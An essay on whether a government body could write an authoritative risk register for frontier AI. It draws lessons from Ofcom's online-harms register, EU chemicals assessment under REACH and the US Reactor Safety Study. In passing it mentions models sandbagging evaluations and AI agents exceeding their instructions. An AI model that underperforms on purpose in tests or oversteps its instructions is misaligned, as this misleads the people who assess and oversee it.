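# Whether a government body could write an authoritative risk register for frontier AI

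## What a frontier AI risk register would contain, and what would make it authoritative

A risk register is a maintained list of things that could go wrong in a field. Each entry records how the harm could come about, how likely and how severe it is, what evidence supports those judgements, and when someone last checked. Companies in many industries keep registers, as do US federal agencies. It is an open question whether a government body could write one for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) that is good enough that companies, regulators and other governments would use it.

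The body writing the register would know less about the models than their developers, the companies that train them, who learn what a new model can do before anyone else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, calls this an information asymmetry. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how a model did on internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, partly for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure.

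### Hazards, risks and ways of finding out

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. High voltage is a hazard even when nobody is near the cable, but the risk depends on the insulation, the fence and the number of people who climb it. An author can therefore name a hazard without estimating its likelihood, while estimating a risk means judging how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, given the safeguards in place. Guide 51 treats a hazard as separate from the event that causes harm, but Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm, so the author of a register would have to choose one definition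 and use it consistently.

Official definitions of a risk register also vary. *Risk Register*, a glossary page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives two. One describes a store of what an organisation has understood about its risks over time. The other describes a central record of current risks for a given scope or organisation, including those it has accepted and those it plans to remove. Bengio and colleagues add priorities, owners and mitigation plans. These definitions suit an organisation that can decide whether to accept a risk or fix it, which a government body describing somebody else's products cannot do.

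Outsiders have few ways to learn about a model. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and either the developer or an outside body may run it. Pre-release access lets an outside body test a model before the developer offers it to customers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gets this access under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for federal access up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners, according to The National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing*.

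Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before release. It is important to a register because outsiders may not see the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use.

### Hazard lists, capability statements and risk estimates

A register could list hazards, state what particular models can do, or estimate likelihood and impact after accounting for safeguards and actual use. These are quite different kinds of content, and much depends on which one people want when they ask for a register.

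A hazard list is the easiest to write from outside, because an author can assemble hazards such as "AI could help attackers disrupt a power grid" from published research, expert interviews and incident databases. Governments have started on this. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) gives guidance on how to categorise AI risks, as Bengio and colleagues note. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chipmaker NVIDIA on its internal repository of hazards, which the company built from stakeholder consultation, market data and incident reports. It also gives NVIDIA's separate, shorter list for frontier models: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; persuasion and manipulation; and discrimination at scale.

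Sorting the risks into categories may be easy, but the choice of categories is not neutral. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that existing frameworks sort risks by source, consequence, context of use or the governance they call for, and sorts its own by impact, from misuse and crime through to catastrophic and existential risks. Deciding what counts as a risk is harder. Feakins and colleagues take the case of goal misspecification, where developers train a model on an objective that only approximates what they want. Someone has to decide whether that is a hazard wherever it occurs, or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Most developers' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and autonomous behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues find that unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less attention.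 A public author could draw the boundary elsewhere without any company's permission. Incident databases would not settle where it should go. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that voluntary reports may favour the events that drew most public attention over the most probable or most severe ones, and a harm that has never happened leaves no report.

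A capability statement describes what a named model did under specific conditions, such as how many test networks it broke into with a given set of tools and number of attempts. Writing one requires access to the model and people who know how to test it. The developer has both, but an outside tester may have neither, or may only be able to type prompts and read the answers. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that such shallow testing misses risks. Deeper access, to training data or the model's internal workings, makes behaviour easier to interpret, but developers worry about its security risks.

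A test score in a register would be close to useless without a note of how the testers got it. Evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer tries or worse tools than a determined user will have a few months later, which understates what the model can do. Researchers have also caught models performing below their ability in tests, a behavior known as sandbagging.

Estimating risk is harder still, because capability is only one input. Ziosi and colleagues say that capability assessments cannot express risk on their own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. To check a model against that limit, an assessor needs test results as well as estimates of how many criminals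 would try, what they could manage without the model, how often the safeguards would stop them and how quickly defenders would respond.

Developers may often not have these estimates to share. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares developers' frameworks with international risk management standards, finds that the frameworks often leave implicit how a test result translates into severity and likelihood. If a developer has not worked that out, a disclosure rule cannot make the missing estimates available. Participants in a meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible and systematic qualitative modelling where it is not. This is sensible, but somebody would still have to do that work.

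The evidence for a risk estimate is also scattered. Ziosi and colleagues divide the data available after a model's release into data on where firms have integrated the model, how people use the resulting applications, and incidents and effects. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some anonymised usage statistics. Firms that build applications on the models have data on their own users. Incident data is held largely in voluntary databases that are not connected to one another.

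A register for the whole industry would also have to set one baseline for measuring risk and apply it to every developer. Mature industries separate inherent risk, before safeguards, from residual risk, after them. Many AI developers instead report marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. If each new model is compared with the last one and is only slightly riskier, every model can be judged acceptable while total risk keeps rising.

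### One entry, field by field

A frontier AI risk register could borrow a format that cybersecurity already uses. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), which covers how to include cyber risks in an organisation's wider risk management, recommends writing out threat scenarios and recording the likelihood and impact of each in a register. A frontier AI entry needs those fields and several more, because the source of the threat keeps changing. A blank entry for an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure would look something like this.

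| Field | What the cyber-attack entry would record | Who holds most of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | AI-assisted intrusion into the systems that run essential services, with no claim about likelihood | Public sources |
| Path to harm | The steps from a user, or an AI agent exceeding its instructions, to a disrupted service, and the steps where AI makes a difference | Security agencies, researchers, developers |
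| Models concerned | Names and versions, including models in internal deployment | Developers |
| Capability evidence | Test results, with the tools, attempts, computing power and depth of access behind them | Developers; outside testers with access |
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters, user vetting and monitoring, and how often testers got past them | Developers; outside testers with access |
| Exposure | Who can use the models and through which products; how well defended the likely targets are | Developers, application builders, infrastructure operators |
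| Likelihood | A probability or band over a stated period, against a stated baseline | Nobody, until someone estimates it |
| Impact | Money, lives or hours of lost service, as a range | Infrastructure operators, government |
| Confidence | How far the estimate rests on tests, incidents or judgement, and where experts disagree | The register's author |
| Date | When each piece of evidence was current, and the last review | The register's author |

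The path to harm is more important than its place in the table suggests, because it connects a test score to a consequence. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method for cyber risk from Rodriguez and others, which involves choosing representative attacks, finding the bottleneck steps that cost attackers most, and estimating how much AI reduces the cost of each. This analysis shows which capability tests matter for the register entry. Without it, an author will tend to record whatever tests exist.

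Safeguards are hard to assess for a different reason. In older industries, practitioners know from long experience how often a control fails. Many AI safeguards are recent, and some have no sustained record of real-world use, so an accurate register would often have to report low confidence that a safeguard works. Ziosi and colleagues also recommend that a register record its scope, assumptions, methods and each change between versions. Readers could then tell whether an estimate changed because circumstances changed or because the author calculated it differently.

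Public bodies already issue statements that fill part of such an entry. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical national infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). The statement, as reported, includes a hazard, a possible attacker, a period and a date, but no specific models or probability.

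### How a register differs from a safety case

Developers already assess their own models, and some of their frameworks refer to safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that one system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Someone writing a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe enough and has to defend it, whereas someone writing a risk register has no such conclusion to defend and can leave an entry open for years.

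They also differ in scope. Feakins and colleagues describe the hazard log, in which an organisation tracks the hazards it must deal with. This is the nearest thing to a register inside a company, but it covers only that company's systems. An industry-wide register would have to include harms that no single developer can see from its own records, such as a flaw in one widely used model that spreads to every hospital and bank relying on it, or a weakness that models from separate companies share.

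Ownership is the other difference, and probably the more important one in practice. In a safety-critical industry, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Nobody owns the combined risk from a dozen competing developers, and a government body could record that risk without having any power to reduce it.

The two kinds of document could still support each other. A public hazard list could set what every developer's safety case has to address, and the safety cases could supply evidence for the public entries. But Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on whether a finished model is fit to release, while those in other industries follow a system from design to retirement. A register built on such safety cases would have the same gap in its coverage of a system's life.

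### Five tests for an author

"Authoritative" could mean that the contents are right or that people have to take notice of them. A useful register needs some of each, and five tests cover both.

- Access: the author can examine the models, including those in internal deployment, and the company information needed to interpret what it finds. Access that a developer can withdraw is weaker than access it must give.
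- Competence: the author's staff can design and run capability evaluations, judge other people's, and turn the results into risk estimates.
- Independence: the author can record findings that developers or ministers would prefer to leave out.
- Currency: the author revises entries quickly enough that they describe the models now in use, inside companies as well as outside.
- Standing: the law requires companies to take account of the register, or those who must use it accept it without being forced to.

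Access is currently the least secure of these. According to reports in September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but The Indian Express also quotes him as saying of reliance on another country's technology that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

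The tests also conflict with one another. A body that depends on developers' goodwill for access has a reason to be lenient with them. Ziosi and colleagues report that many supposedly external audits were hybrids, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. Competence raises a similar difficulty, because only a handful of well-resourced organisations can run rigorous evaluations, and a public body may have to hire from them or rely on them.

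It is hard to keep a register current and also give it legal standing, because legal force generally brings consultation and formal procedure, which take time. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has faced the same problem with its register of risks for online services.

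## Ofcom's register of risks for online services

British law already requires a public body, Ofcom, to write a risk register for an industry. Section 98 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires it to assess how online services expose people in the UK to harm, and to publish its findings. The main result is the Illegal Harms Register of Risks, part of Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024). The rules cover social networks, messaging apps, games, marketplaces and search engines, more than 100,000 services by Ofcom's count. As with frontier AI, the companies know more about their products than the regulator does, and the products keep changing.

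### What section 98 requires

Ofcom's first task is to assess three groups of risks, which it may do together or separately. The first is harm from illegal content on "user-to-user" services, where people see what other users post or send, and from the use of those services to commit or assist the priority offences that Parliament listed in the Act. The second is harm from illegal content in search results. The third is the harm that content can do to children of different ages.

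In each assessment, Ofcom must identify the characteristics of services that affect the risk and judge how much they matter. The Act mentions functionalities (such as livestreaming or direct messaging), user base, business model, and governance and other systems. The list is not exhaustive, which allowed Ofcom to add service type, recommender systems and commercial profile (a company's size, maturity and rate of growth). The register therefore mostly covers features that many services share, and it contains no verdicts on named companies.

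Ofcom must publish the findings of each assessment in a register as soon as reasonably practicable after completing it. It must also prepare and publish risk profiles, which are short lists of the characteristics that tend to raise risk and the harms that go with each. Ofcom can group services for these profiles as it thinks appropriate. It must review and revise the assessments and profiles "from time to time" to keep them up to date, but section 98 sets no interval.

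Every service in scope has a legal duty to carry out its own risk assessment and to take account of the relevant risk profile when it does. It must also keep the assessment up to date, including when Ofcom makes a significant change to the profile. The profiles are two summary tables, one for user-to-user services and one for search. Ofcom's *Risk assessment guidance and risk profiles* only recommends that companies also read the register, which contains the hundreds of pages of evidence behind the tables.

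### How Ofcom compiled it

Ofcom issued a call for evidence in July 2022, before it had a duty to produce the register. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, and Ofcom published a draft register that November. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 February 2024, according to HSF Kramer's *Online Safety Act Ofcom publishes illegal harms codes of practice*, and drew 199 responses. Ofcom ran a further consultation in August 2024 on animal cruelty and torture, because Parliament had made animal cruelty a priority offence too late for the draft. Ofcom published the final version on 16 December 2024, about 13 months after the draft and 29 months after the call for evidence. Services then had until 16 March 2025 to complete their own risk assessments.

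The register is more than 470 pages long, including its annexes. It sorts over 130 priority offences into 17 kinds of harm, up from 15 in the draft, and gives each kind a chapter. Six more chapters cover other offences, such as cyberflashing and sending flashing images to people with epilepsy. One chapter deals with search services and one with company governance.

Ofcom cites well over 1,000 sources and says it reviewed hundreds more that it did not use. The cited sources include academic papers, Ofcom's own surveys, government and police material, charities' research and information from the services. Staff judged sources on five criteria: method, robustness (mainly the sample and the analysis), ethics, independence from interested parties, and "narrative", meaning whether the conclusions followed from the findings. Ofcom also used podcasts, videos and investigative journalism where academic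 research had not kept up with a harm, and acknowledged that this material may be less rigorous. That seems reasonable for a register that has to stay current.

Ofcom seems to have made little use of compulsory disclosure in writing its first register. By its own account, it drew on published research, its own surveys and voluntary submissions. The Act gives Ofcom powers to demand information from companies, but Ofcom does not mention formal demands when describing its evidence, and the draft appeared only weeks after the Act passed. Clean Up the Internet, a campaign group, praised the draft and urged Ofcom to start using those powers "soon and regularly".

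Even a well-resourced body like Ofcom finds it hard to keep its figures consistent. The register gives the share of UK internet users who had come across potentially harmful content in the previous four weeks as 68%, but the Ofcom volume explaining the register, published the same day, gives it as 63%. The two documents may draw on different rounds of the same survey, but a reader cannot tell which figure to use.

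Ofcom developed a separate register for children in the same way, publishing a draft in May 2024 and the final version in April 2025 alongside *Protecting children from harms online* (2025). Ofcom's *The causes and impacts of online harms to children* describes a similar revision, in which staff added a broad range of new sources after consultation. The children's register covers content that is legal but harmful to children. It has two lists of specified content and a category called "non-designated content", for anything on neither list that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children.

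### From evidence to duty: terrorism and the search box

Many services have a search box that lets users look through other people's posts. In the November 2023 draft profile, Ofcom associated that feature with drugs, firearms, extreme pornography and fraud, but not with terrorism.

Ofcom received more evidence on terrorism during the consultation. Respondents included Jonathan Hall KC (the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and Tech Against Terrorism. Ofcom then added content searching as a risk factor in the terrorism chapter, because people who search for terrorist material are more likely to come across it. It also added age, citing European police reporting and Home Office statistics on the Prevent counter-radicalisation programme.

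The finished chapter lists the offences, describes how terrorists use online services and reviews the evidence for each characteristic. To indicate scale, it cites an Ofcom survey in which 8% of internet users aged 13 and over said they had seen content encouraging extremism, radicalisation or terrorism in the past four weeks. After consultation respondents questioned such figures, Ofcom explained more clearly how the research defined this content and added statistics that use other definitions.

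Ofcom includes a link from the register in the profile only if it considers the evidence particularly strong. It judges this qualitatively because comparable numbers do not exist across the harms. The link between content searching and terrorism met this standard, so the final profile lists terrorism in the row for services where users can search other users' content.

Suppose a company runs a forum for motorcycle enthusiasts. It works through Ofcom's yes-or-no questions about its features, answers yes to the one about searching posts, and so has to take account of terrorism in its assessment. It then looks at evidence from its own service, including how well its moderation works, and assigns a risk level. It can decide that the risk is negligible if it has evidence for that. Every service must assess all 17 kinds of priority illegal content, including terrorism, so the profile mainly helps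 the company decide which kinds to examine most closely.

Ofcom supplies the hazard, the path to harm and the general evidence, but the company has to estimate the risk on its own service, such as how likely terrorist content is on the motorcycle forum. This is encouraging for frontier AI, because a public body could do Ofcom's part without knowing everything about each model. But a register on this pattern would leave the hardest part, estimating the risk, to the developers.

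### What respondents objected to

Ofcom reports that no respondent called its overall method wrong. They disputed particular links, and the evidence for them, at length.

The games industry's trade body, Ukie, objected to the association between gaming services and child sexual abuse. It said that only 0.00025% of the reports of abuse material or grooming that reached the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children came from video game platforms. Ofcom accepted that games accounted for a much smaller share than social media but kept the link. It answered that victims underreport grooming, the quality of companies' reporting varies, and many games let children talk to strangers. Ofcom is probably right that few reports can mean poor reporting, but on that reasoning an industry would struggle to prove itself safe with any outside data.

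Google complained that merely having a feature triggered a risk factor, however few people used it. Reddit called the approach "guilty until proven innocent". Other companies said Ofcom was asking about theoretical risk before safeguards and ignoring the risk that remained after them. Ofcom replied that a risk profile does not determine any service's risk level, and it rewrote its guidance to make clear that companies should take their existing safeguards into account. It also told them to be cautious where the evidence that a safeguard works is inconclusive.

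Ofcom acknowledged that it had less evidence on search services than on social media, and little on extreme pornography, people smuggling, trafficking or firearms. Law and ethics restrict research on some of these subjects. Ofcom reasoned that thin evidence did not show an absence of harm, so it kept the chapters and filled them out with its own judgement and advice from police and specialist agencies. The consultation closed some gaps, allowing Ofcom to add firearms offences to the profile rows for anonymous posting and encrypted messaging.

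Some respondents objected that the draft treated unlawful immigration and human trafficking together. Ofcom separated them after the Scottish Government and the Global Alliance Against Traffic in Women pointed out that unlawful immigration is an offence against the state, while trafficking is an offence against a person, and that different people are at risk from each.

Ofcom treated new harms unevenly. Animal cruelty went from consultation to finished chapter in about four months, but Parliament had already declared it a priority offence, so Ofcom only had to gather the evidence. Parliament had made no similar decision about generative AI. Several respondents asked for more on it, and Ofcom added material on AI-generated abuse images, deepfake fraud and terrorist propaganda. Trust Alliance Group wanted AI-generated content to become a separate risk factor, but the final profiles contained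 no new risk factors.

The register's introduction also covers the subject closest to frontier AI, describing chatbots that encouraged self-harm or explained how to make explosives. Its evidence comes from press reports and the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI described its own tests of the model. According to the footnotes, Ofcom staff last consulted the system card in October 2023, 14 months before the register was published. Ofcom says in a footnote that it left some of the chatbot examples out of the detailed analysis because the evidence was limited.

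### Whether firms attend only to listed hazards

A company that works through an official register may treat it as complete and stop looking for other hazards. The register could then make unlisted hazards more dangerous than they were before.

Battersea Dogs & Cats Home asked why Ofcom's risk profiles left out links with limited evidence. It argued that a company would be more likely to look for animal cruelty, and to recognise it, if it saw it listed against a feature. The Financial Conduct Authority and UK Finance also asked Ofcom to list fraud against many more features. Ofcom agreed to some, including commenting and hyperlinks, but refused others, such as livestreaming and recommender systems.

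Ofcom answered that it had to balance detail against ease of use. It said the profiles are not exhaustive, they are the first step of a four-step process, and companies that want more detail can read the register. This is a fair answer for harms on the statutory list, because companies must assess all of those whatever the profile contains. But companies don't have to read the register, and a small firm with no risk staff will probably read only the profile table.

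Ofcom's approach works less well for harms that nobody has listed yet. The adult regime requires companies to consider other illegal content, which helps only if the new harm is already a crime. The children's regime handles unlisted harms better, because its non-designated category requires companies to look for serious harms that Ofcom has not named. A frontier AI register would need a similar requirement, because new capabilities can create hazards that nobody had listed the year before.

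### Ofcom against the five tests

Ofcom does best on standing, because the law requires every company to take Ofcom's risk profiles into account in its own assessment. Large companies also seem to accept the work. Microsoft, Meta and LinkedIn all called the profiles clear or helpful in their responses.

Ofcom also appears to be independent. Section 98 does not require a minister to approve the register, and Ofcom kept findings that Google, Reddit and the games industry disliked. However, Parliament limits Ofcom's freedom by deciding which offences have priority.

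Access to information is harder to judge. Ofcom could observe much of what it needed from outside and had legal powers it could use if needed. The register is less thorough where the relevant facts lay inside companies. Ofcom attributes its gap on search services partly to a lack of public information about how they work, and says research on companies' governance and internal systems is patchy.

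Ofcom showed that it was competent to commission surveys, review a large literature and revise its views in detail. But the work mainly required it to read and weigh evidence, and none of it resembled a capability evaluation.

The weak point is keeping the register up to date. Ofcom took 13 months to go from draft to final version, and several generations of AI models would appear in that time. Ofcom did not consult on updates to the illegal harms register until 24 March 2026, 15 months after the first edition, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications closes consultation on Draft Updated Register of Risks* (2026). That consultation lasted a month and covered only extracts, so revisions can evidently go faster than the first edition did.

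### How far the analogy holds

Ofcom's evidence came largely from harm that had already happened. The register cites the NSPCC, a children's charity, which reported that police recorded more than 7,000 offences of sexual communication with a child in 2023/24. In Ofcom's own research, 87% of adult internet users had come across a scam or fraud online, and a quarter of those had lost money. Similar evidence exists for some harms from frontier AI, and Ofcom's chapters on fraud and abuse images already include it. But there are no victims to survey or crime figures to count for AI-assisted biological weapons.

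Ofcom could also draw on years of published research from many disciplines. Livestreaming works much the same way from year to year, so a study of how terrorists used it in 2019 was still useful to Ofcom in 2024. The research literature on AI is growing, but much of it concerns particular models, and a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

Online services and AI models are more alike in how outsiders can study them. Researchers can open an account on a video site and record what it recommends, and they can put questions to a public AI model. Studying the AI model is easier in one respect, because researchers can repeat the same test a thousand times without waiting for an offender to act. Outside researchers can't do any of this with a model that a developer uses only internally. Ofcom had a milder form of that problem with search engines, where the public could at least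 see the results page.

Ofcom also had over 100,000 services to cover, so it could write about kinds of service and add that its examples were no judgement on the companies involved. Frontier AI has few developers, so an entry about models with a rare capability might describe a single company's product. That would make the wording contentious and could expose commercial secrets. But with so few developers, a register's author could question every one of them directly.

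Ofcom's use of risk profiles based on a service's characteristics is probably the idea most worth copying. An AI register could link hazards to features such as running code unsupervised, having publicly downloadable weights, or working inside the developer's own systems. These entries would stay relevant longer than entries about named models, and a developer would know which ones applied to a new system before anyone outside the company had heard of it.

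Ofcom's rule of evidence for the profiles would work badly for frontier AI. Ofcom could be strict because most of the harms were common enough to have left a record. A frontier AI register that followed the same rule would include deepfake fraud but leave out the rare catastrophes that are the main reason for wanting a register. Chemical and nuclear regulators have long had to deal with accidents that are too rare to count.

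## State-written hazard analysis in chemicals and nuclear power

In two older industries, the state wrote the hazard analysis for products that companies understood better than it did. From 1993, European governments assessed industrial chemicals one at a time. In the early 1970s, the US government tried to calculate how often a nuclear reactor would have a major accident and what the consequences would be. Both efforts produced useful work, but the authorities later passed most of the writing to the companies.

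### Chemicals, one substance at a time

By September 1981, companies had more than 100,000 chemical substances on the European market. They had to test any substance they introduced later before selling it, but not these "existing" substances, which still made up over 99% of the total volume two decades later. The European Community tried to address this backlog through the Existing Substances Regulation (No 793/93).

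*Historical Legislation* (2012), a chapter from a manual by the Institute for European Environmental Policy (IEEP), describes the procedure. Any firm that made or imported more than 10 tonnes of a substance a year had to tell the European Commission how much it handled and for what uses. Above 1,000 tonnes, it also had to supply any data it could find on the substance's toxicity and what happens to it in the environment. The Commission used this to draw up priority lists, and a member state then assessed each listed substance. Companies had six months to hand over all information relevant to the risk, and if basic test results were missing, they had to run the tests and report within a year.

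Few substances got through this procedure, according to figures from IEEP, the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001) and the oil industry body Concawe (2006).

| Stage | Number of substances | Source |
|---|---|---|
| On the market in 1981 | 100,106 | European Commission |
| Sold in volumes above 1 tonne a year (2001 estimate) | 30,000 | European Commission |
| Made or imported in volumes above 1,000 tonnes a year | About 2,700 | Concawe |
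| On the four priority lists, 1994 to 2000 | 141 | IEEP |
| With conclusions published by 2004 | 28 | IEEP |

National authorities could do this work well once they had the data. Their assessments led to Europe-wide restrictions on short-chain chlorinated paraffins, two brominated flame retardants and nonylphenol. Britain wrote all of those assessments, one of them jointly with France. But a backlog remained after the regulation lapsed in June 2008. The European Chemicals Agency's *Evaluation under REACH Progress Report 2009* (2010) still had an annex on finishing the assessments of 29 existing substances.

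The European Commission blamed the delays partly on the rules for demanding evidence. An authority that wanted further tests had to prove that a substance might present a serious risk, which it could hardly ever do without test results, and then take the request through a lengthy committee procedure. A company could therefore keep selling a product it knew little about, and investigating the product could give the authorities evidence to act on. The authorities also had little information on exposure, because the regulation placed duties on makers and importers but not on the firms that used the substances in their own products.

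Even manufacturers could find the process too slow. In 1997 the European vinyl industry asked for faster assessments of five phthalates, because parents were worried about soft plastic toys that children chew. In December 1999 the EU introduced a three-month ban on phthalates in such toys. It kept renewing the ban while it negotiated a permanent one, and the 2004 renewal ran until September 2005.

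### "No data, no market"

In 2001 the European Commission concluded that companies, rather than the authorities, should produce the data and assess the risks, because companies made, imported and used the substances. The campaign group WWF complained that the Commission's plan had no automatic ban on substances whose makers failed to register them properly, and urged the principle "no data, no market". The European Union put that principle into practice in *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it.

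REACH reversed the incentive to stay ignorant, because missing data, which had kept substances on the market under the old rules, could now keep them off. This is probably the best argument for putting the burden of analysis on industry, and it would apply even if the authorities had unlimited staff. The practical arguments are that a company knows what it makes, can commission a test without a committee's permission, and can ask its customers how they use the product. In *Chemical Reaction*, Black (2008) quotes the explanation that industry already manages the risk and REACH makes it "put on paper" what it knows.

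Companies accepted the principle but argued over how far it should go. The European Commission received more than 6,000 responses when it consulted on a draft in 2003, 42% of them from industry, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)644-1* (2003). It then exempted polymers from registration, reduced testing requirements for substances made in small amounts and cut the number of safety assessments.

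A registration dossier covers a substance's identity, properties and safe use, and must give more detail at higher tonnages. At 10 tonnes a year or more, the company must also write a chemical safety report. Companies had until 2010 to register existing substances in the highest volumes and until 2018 for the lowest.

The authorities remained responsible for checking. ECHA checks that each dossier is complete before issuing a registration number, but it doesn't assess the quality of the data at that stage. The law originally required it to examine at least 5% of dossiers thoroughly. In 2020 the Commission raised that minimum to 20%, with deadlines in 2023 for the higher tonnages and 2027 for the lower ones. ECHA also rules on companies' proposals for animal tests, national authorities investigate substances they suspect of causing harm, and governments can still seek EU-wide restrictions.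 ECHA can demand missing information, but it cannot make a company adopt stricter safety measures than its dossier proposes. Its decisions need the unanimous support of the member states, and the Commission decides if they disagree.

### What the compliance checks found

Companies have often filed poor dossiers that leave out information the law assumes they have. ECHA ran 183 compliance checks in 2016 and made 168 requests for missing information (Citeline, *ECHA Report*, 2017). In a later round, it asked for more information on 211 of 286 registrations (Food Packaging Forum, 2019). In 2025 it ran 214 checks and sent 208 requests (Product Safety Letter, *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025*, 2026). These rates probably make the average dossier look worse than it is, because ECHA concentrates on substances of concern and dossiers with suspected gaps. A recent five-year review found that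 quality had improved, according to EU Transition Pathways, an official EU website.

Some of the early mistakes were basic. Companies did not always make clear whether the substance they had tested was the one they were registering. Some left out tests and gave weak scientific reasons for doing so.

By the end of 2025, ECHA had reviewed 16,100 dossiers, or 23.5% of the total, well above the original 5%, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). Getting companies to fix the problems is harder. ECHA received 241 replies to its data requests in 2025, judged 70% of them sufficient and urged national authorities to take enforcement action on the rest. CDX's *ECHA REF-12 Results* (2025) also reports that inspectors making targeted checks on imports found that one in three substances in mixtures lacked a required registration.

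The in-depth assessments that governments still do themselves remain slow. *Substance evaluation under REACH report*, from the European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, says national authorities had finished assessing 94 of about 22,000 registered chemicals by the end of 2018. The authorities judged 46 of them unsafe in their current use. Restrictions also take a lot of work. The European Commission's restrictions roadmap estimates that ECHA can normally prepare three or four a year.

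The authorities have made faster progress by dealing with substances in groups. Five countries wrote a single restriction proposal for PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals. Between 2019 and 2023, ECHA screened 6,000 substances in groups and found that about 1,900 might need regulatory action, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). For more than two-thirds of those, it needs more data to confirm the hazard. This screening came after companies had to file their data, and it is much closer to a public register of the whole market than anything the authorities produced under the 1993 regulation.

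### The Reactor Safety Study

American officials assessing nuclear power had far fewer products to examine, but each was extremely complicated, and nobody had a record of the accident they most feared.

Industry had tried to calculate the odds of a reactor disaster first. In 1953 General Electric (GE), which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, proposed to work out the probability from the small malfunctions that could cause one. Although it had better access to the reactors than any outsider, GE realised within eight months that it could not get realistic numbers, and in 1964 its staff admitted that their later efforts had failed too. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), notes that GE's statisticians were unfamiliar with the reactors and its engineers with the statistics.

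The government had political reasons for wanting a new study of nuclear accidents. In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published alarming estimates of the damage a major accident could do. A 1965 update estimated even worse damage, and the AEC did not publish it. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update in 1970, the AEC refused but promised a new study.

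The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the work with Saul Levine of its own staff. The project took three years, cost $3 million and involved more than 50 people, according to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*. The final report, WASH-1400, came out in October 1975, after the NRC had taken over regulation from the AEC.

Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leak in the cooling system, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Each route through the tree is an accident sequence. A fault tree takes one failure, such as the loss of the emergency pumps, and works backwards to the broken parts, power cuts and human mistakes that could cause it. An "or" gate in a fault tree means that any one of several causes is enough, while an "and" gate means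 that they must all occur. For a leak followed by the failure of two pumps, the calculation is:

frequency of the sequence = frequency of the leak × probability that pump A fails × probability that pump B fails, given that A has failed

Suppose a leak happens once in ten years and each pump fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and a leak with both pumps failing occurs about once in 100,000 years. Now suppose one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both. Both pumps then fail about one time in 1,000, and the accident becomes roughly ten times more frequent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the study's handling of such failures was one of its main weaknesses.

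The team studied two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used the results to describe the risk from American commercial reactors in general. The study depended on detailed information from the management and staff of both plants, according to a reader's comment on *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a blog post by Wellock, the NRC's historian.

The results changed the priorities of engineers, who had worried mostly about a large pipe breaking and quickly draining the reactor of coolant. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks mattered more than people had thought, and drew attention to the loss of all electrical power at a plant. The team estimated that accidents were more frequent than experts had expected, but that most would do less damage than expected.

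### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

The study's analysis was far less certain than its executive summary suggested. When the NRC released the report, it announced that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance each year of being killed in a reactor accident. Critics attacked the figures, and Congressman Morris Udall complained that the summary was misleading. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

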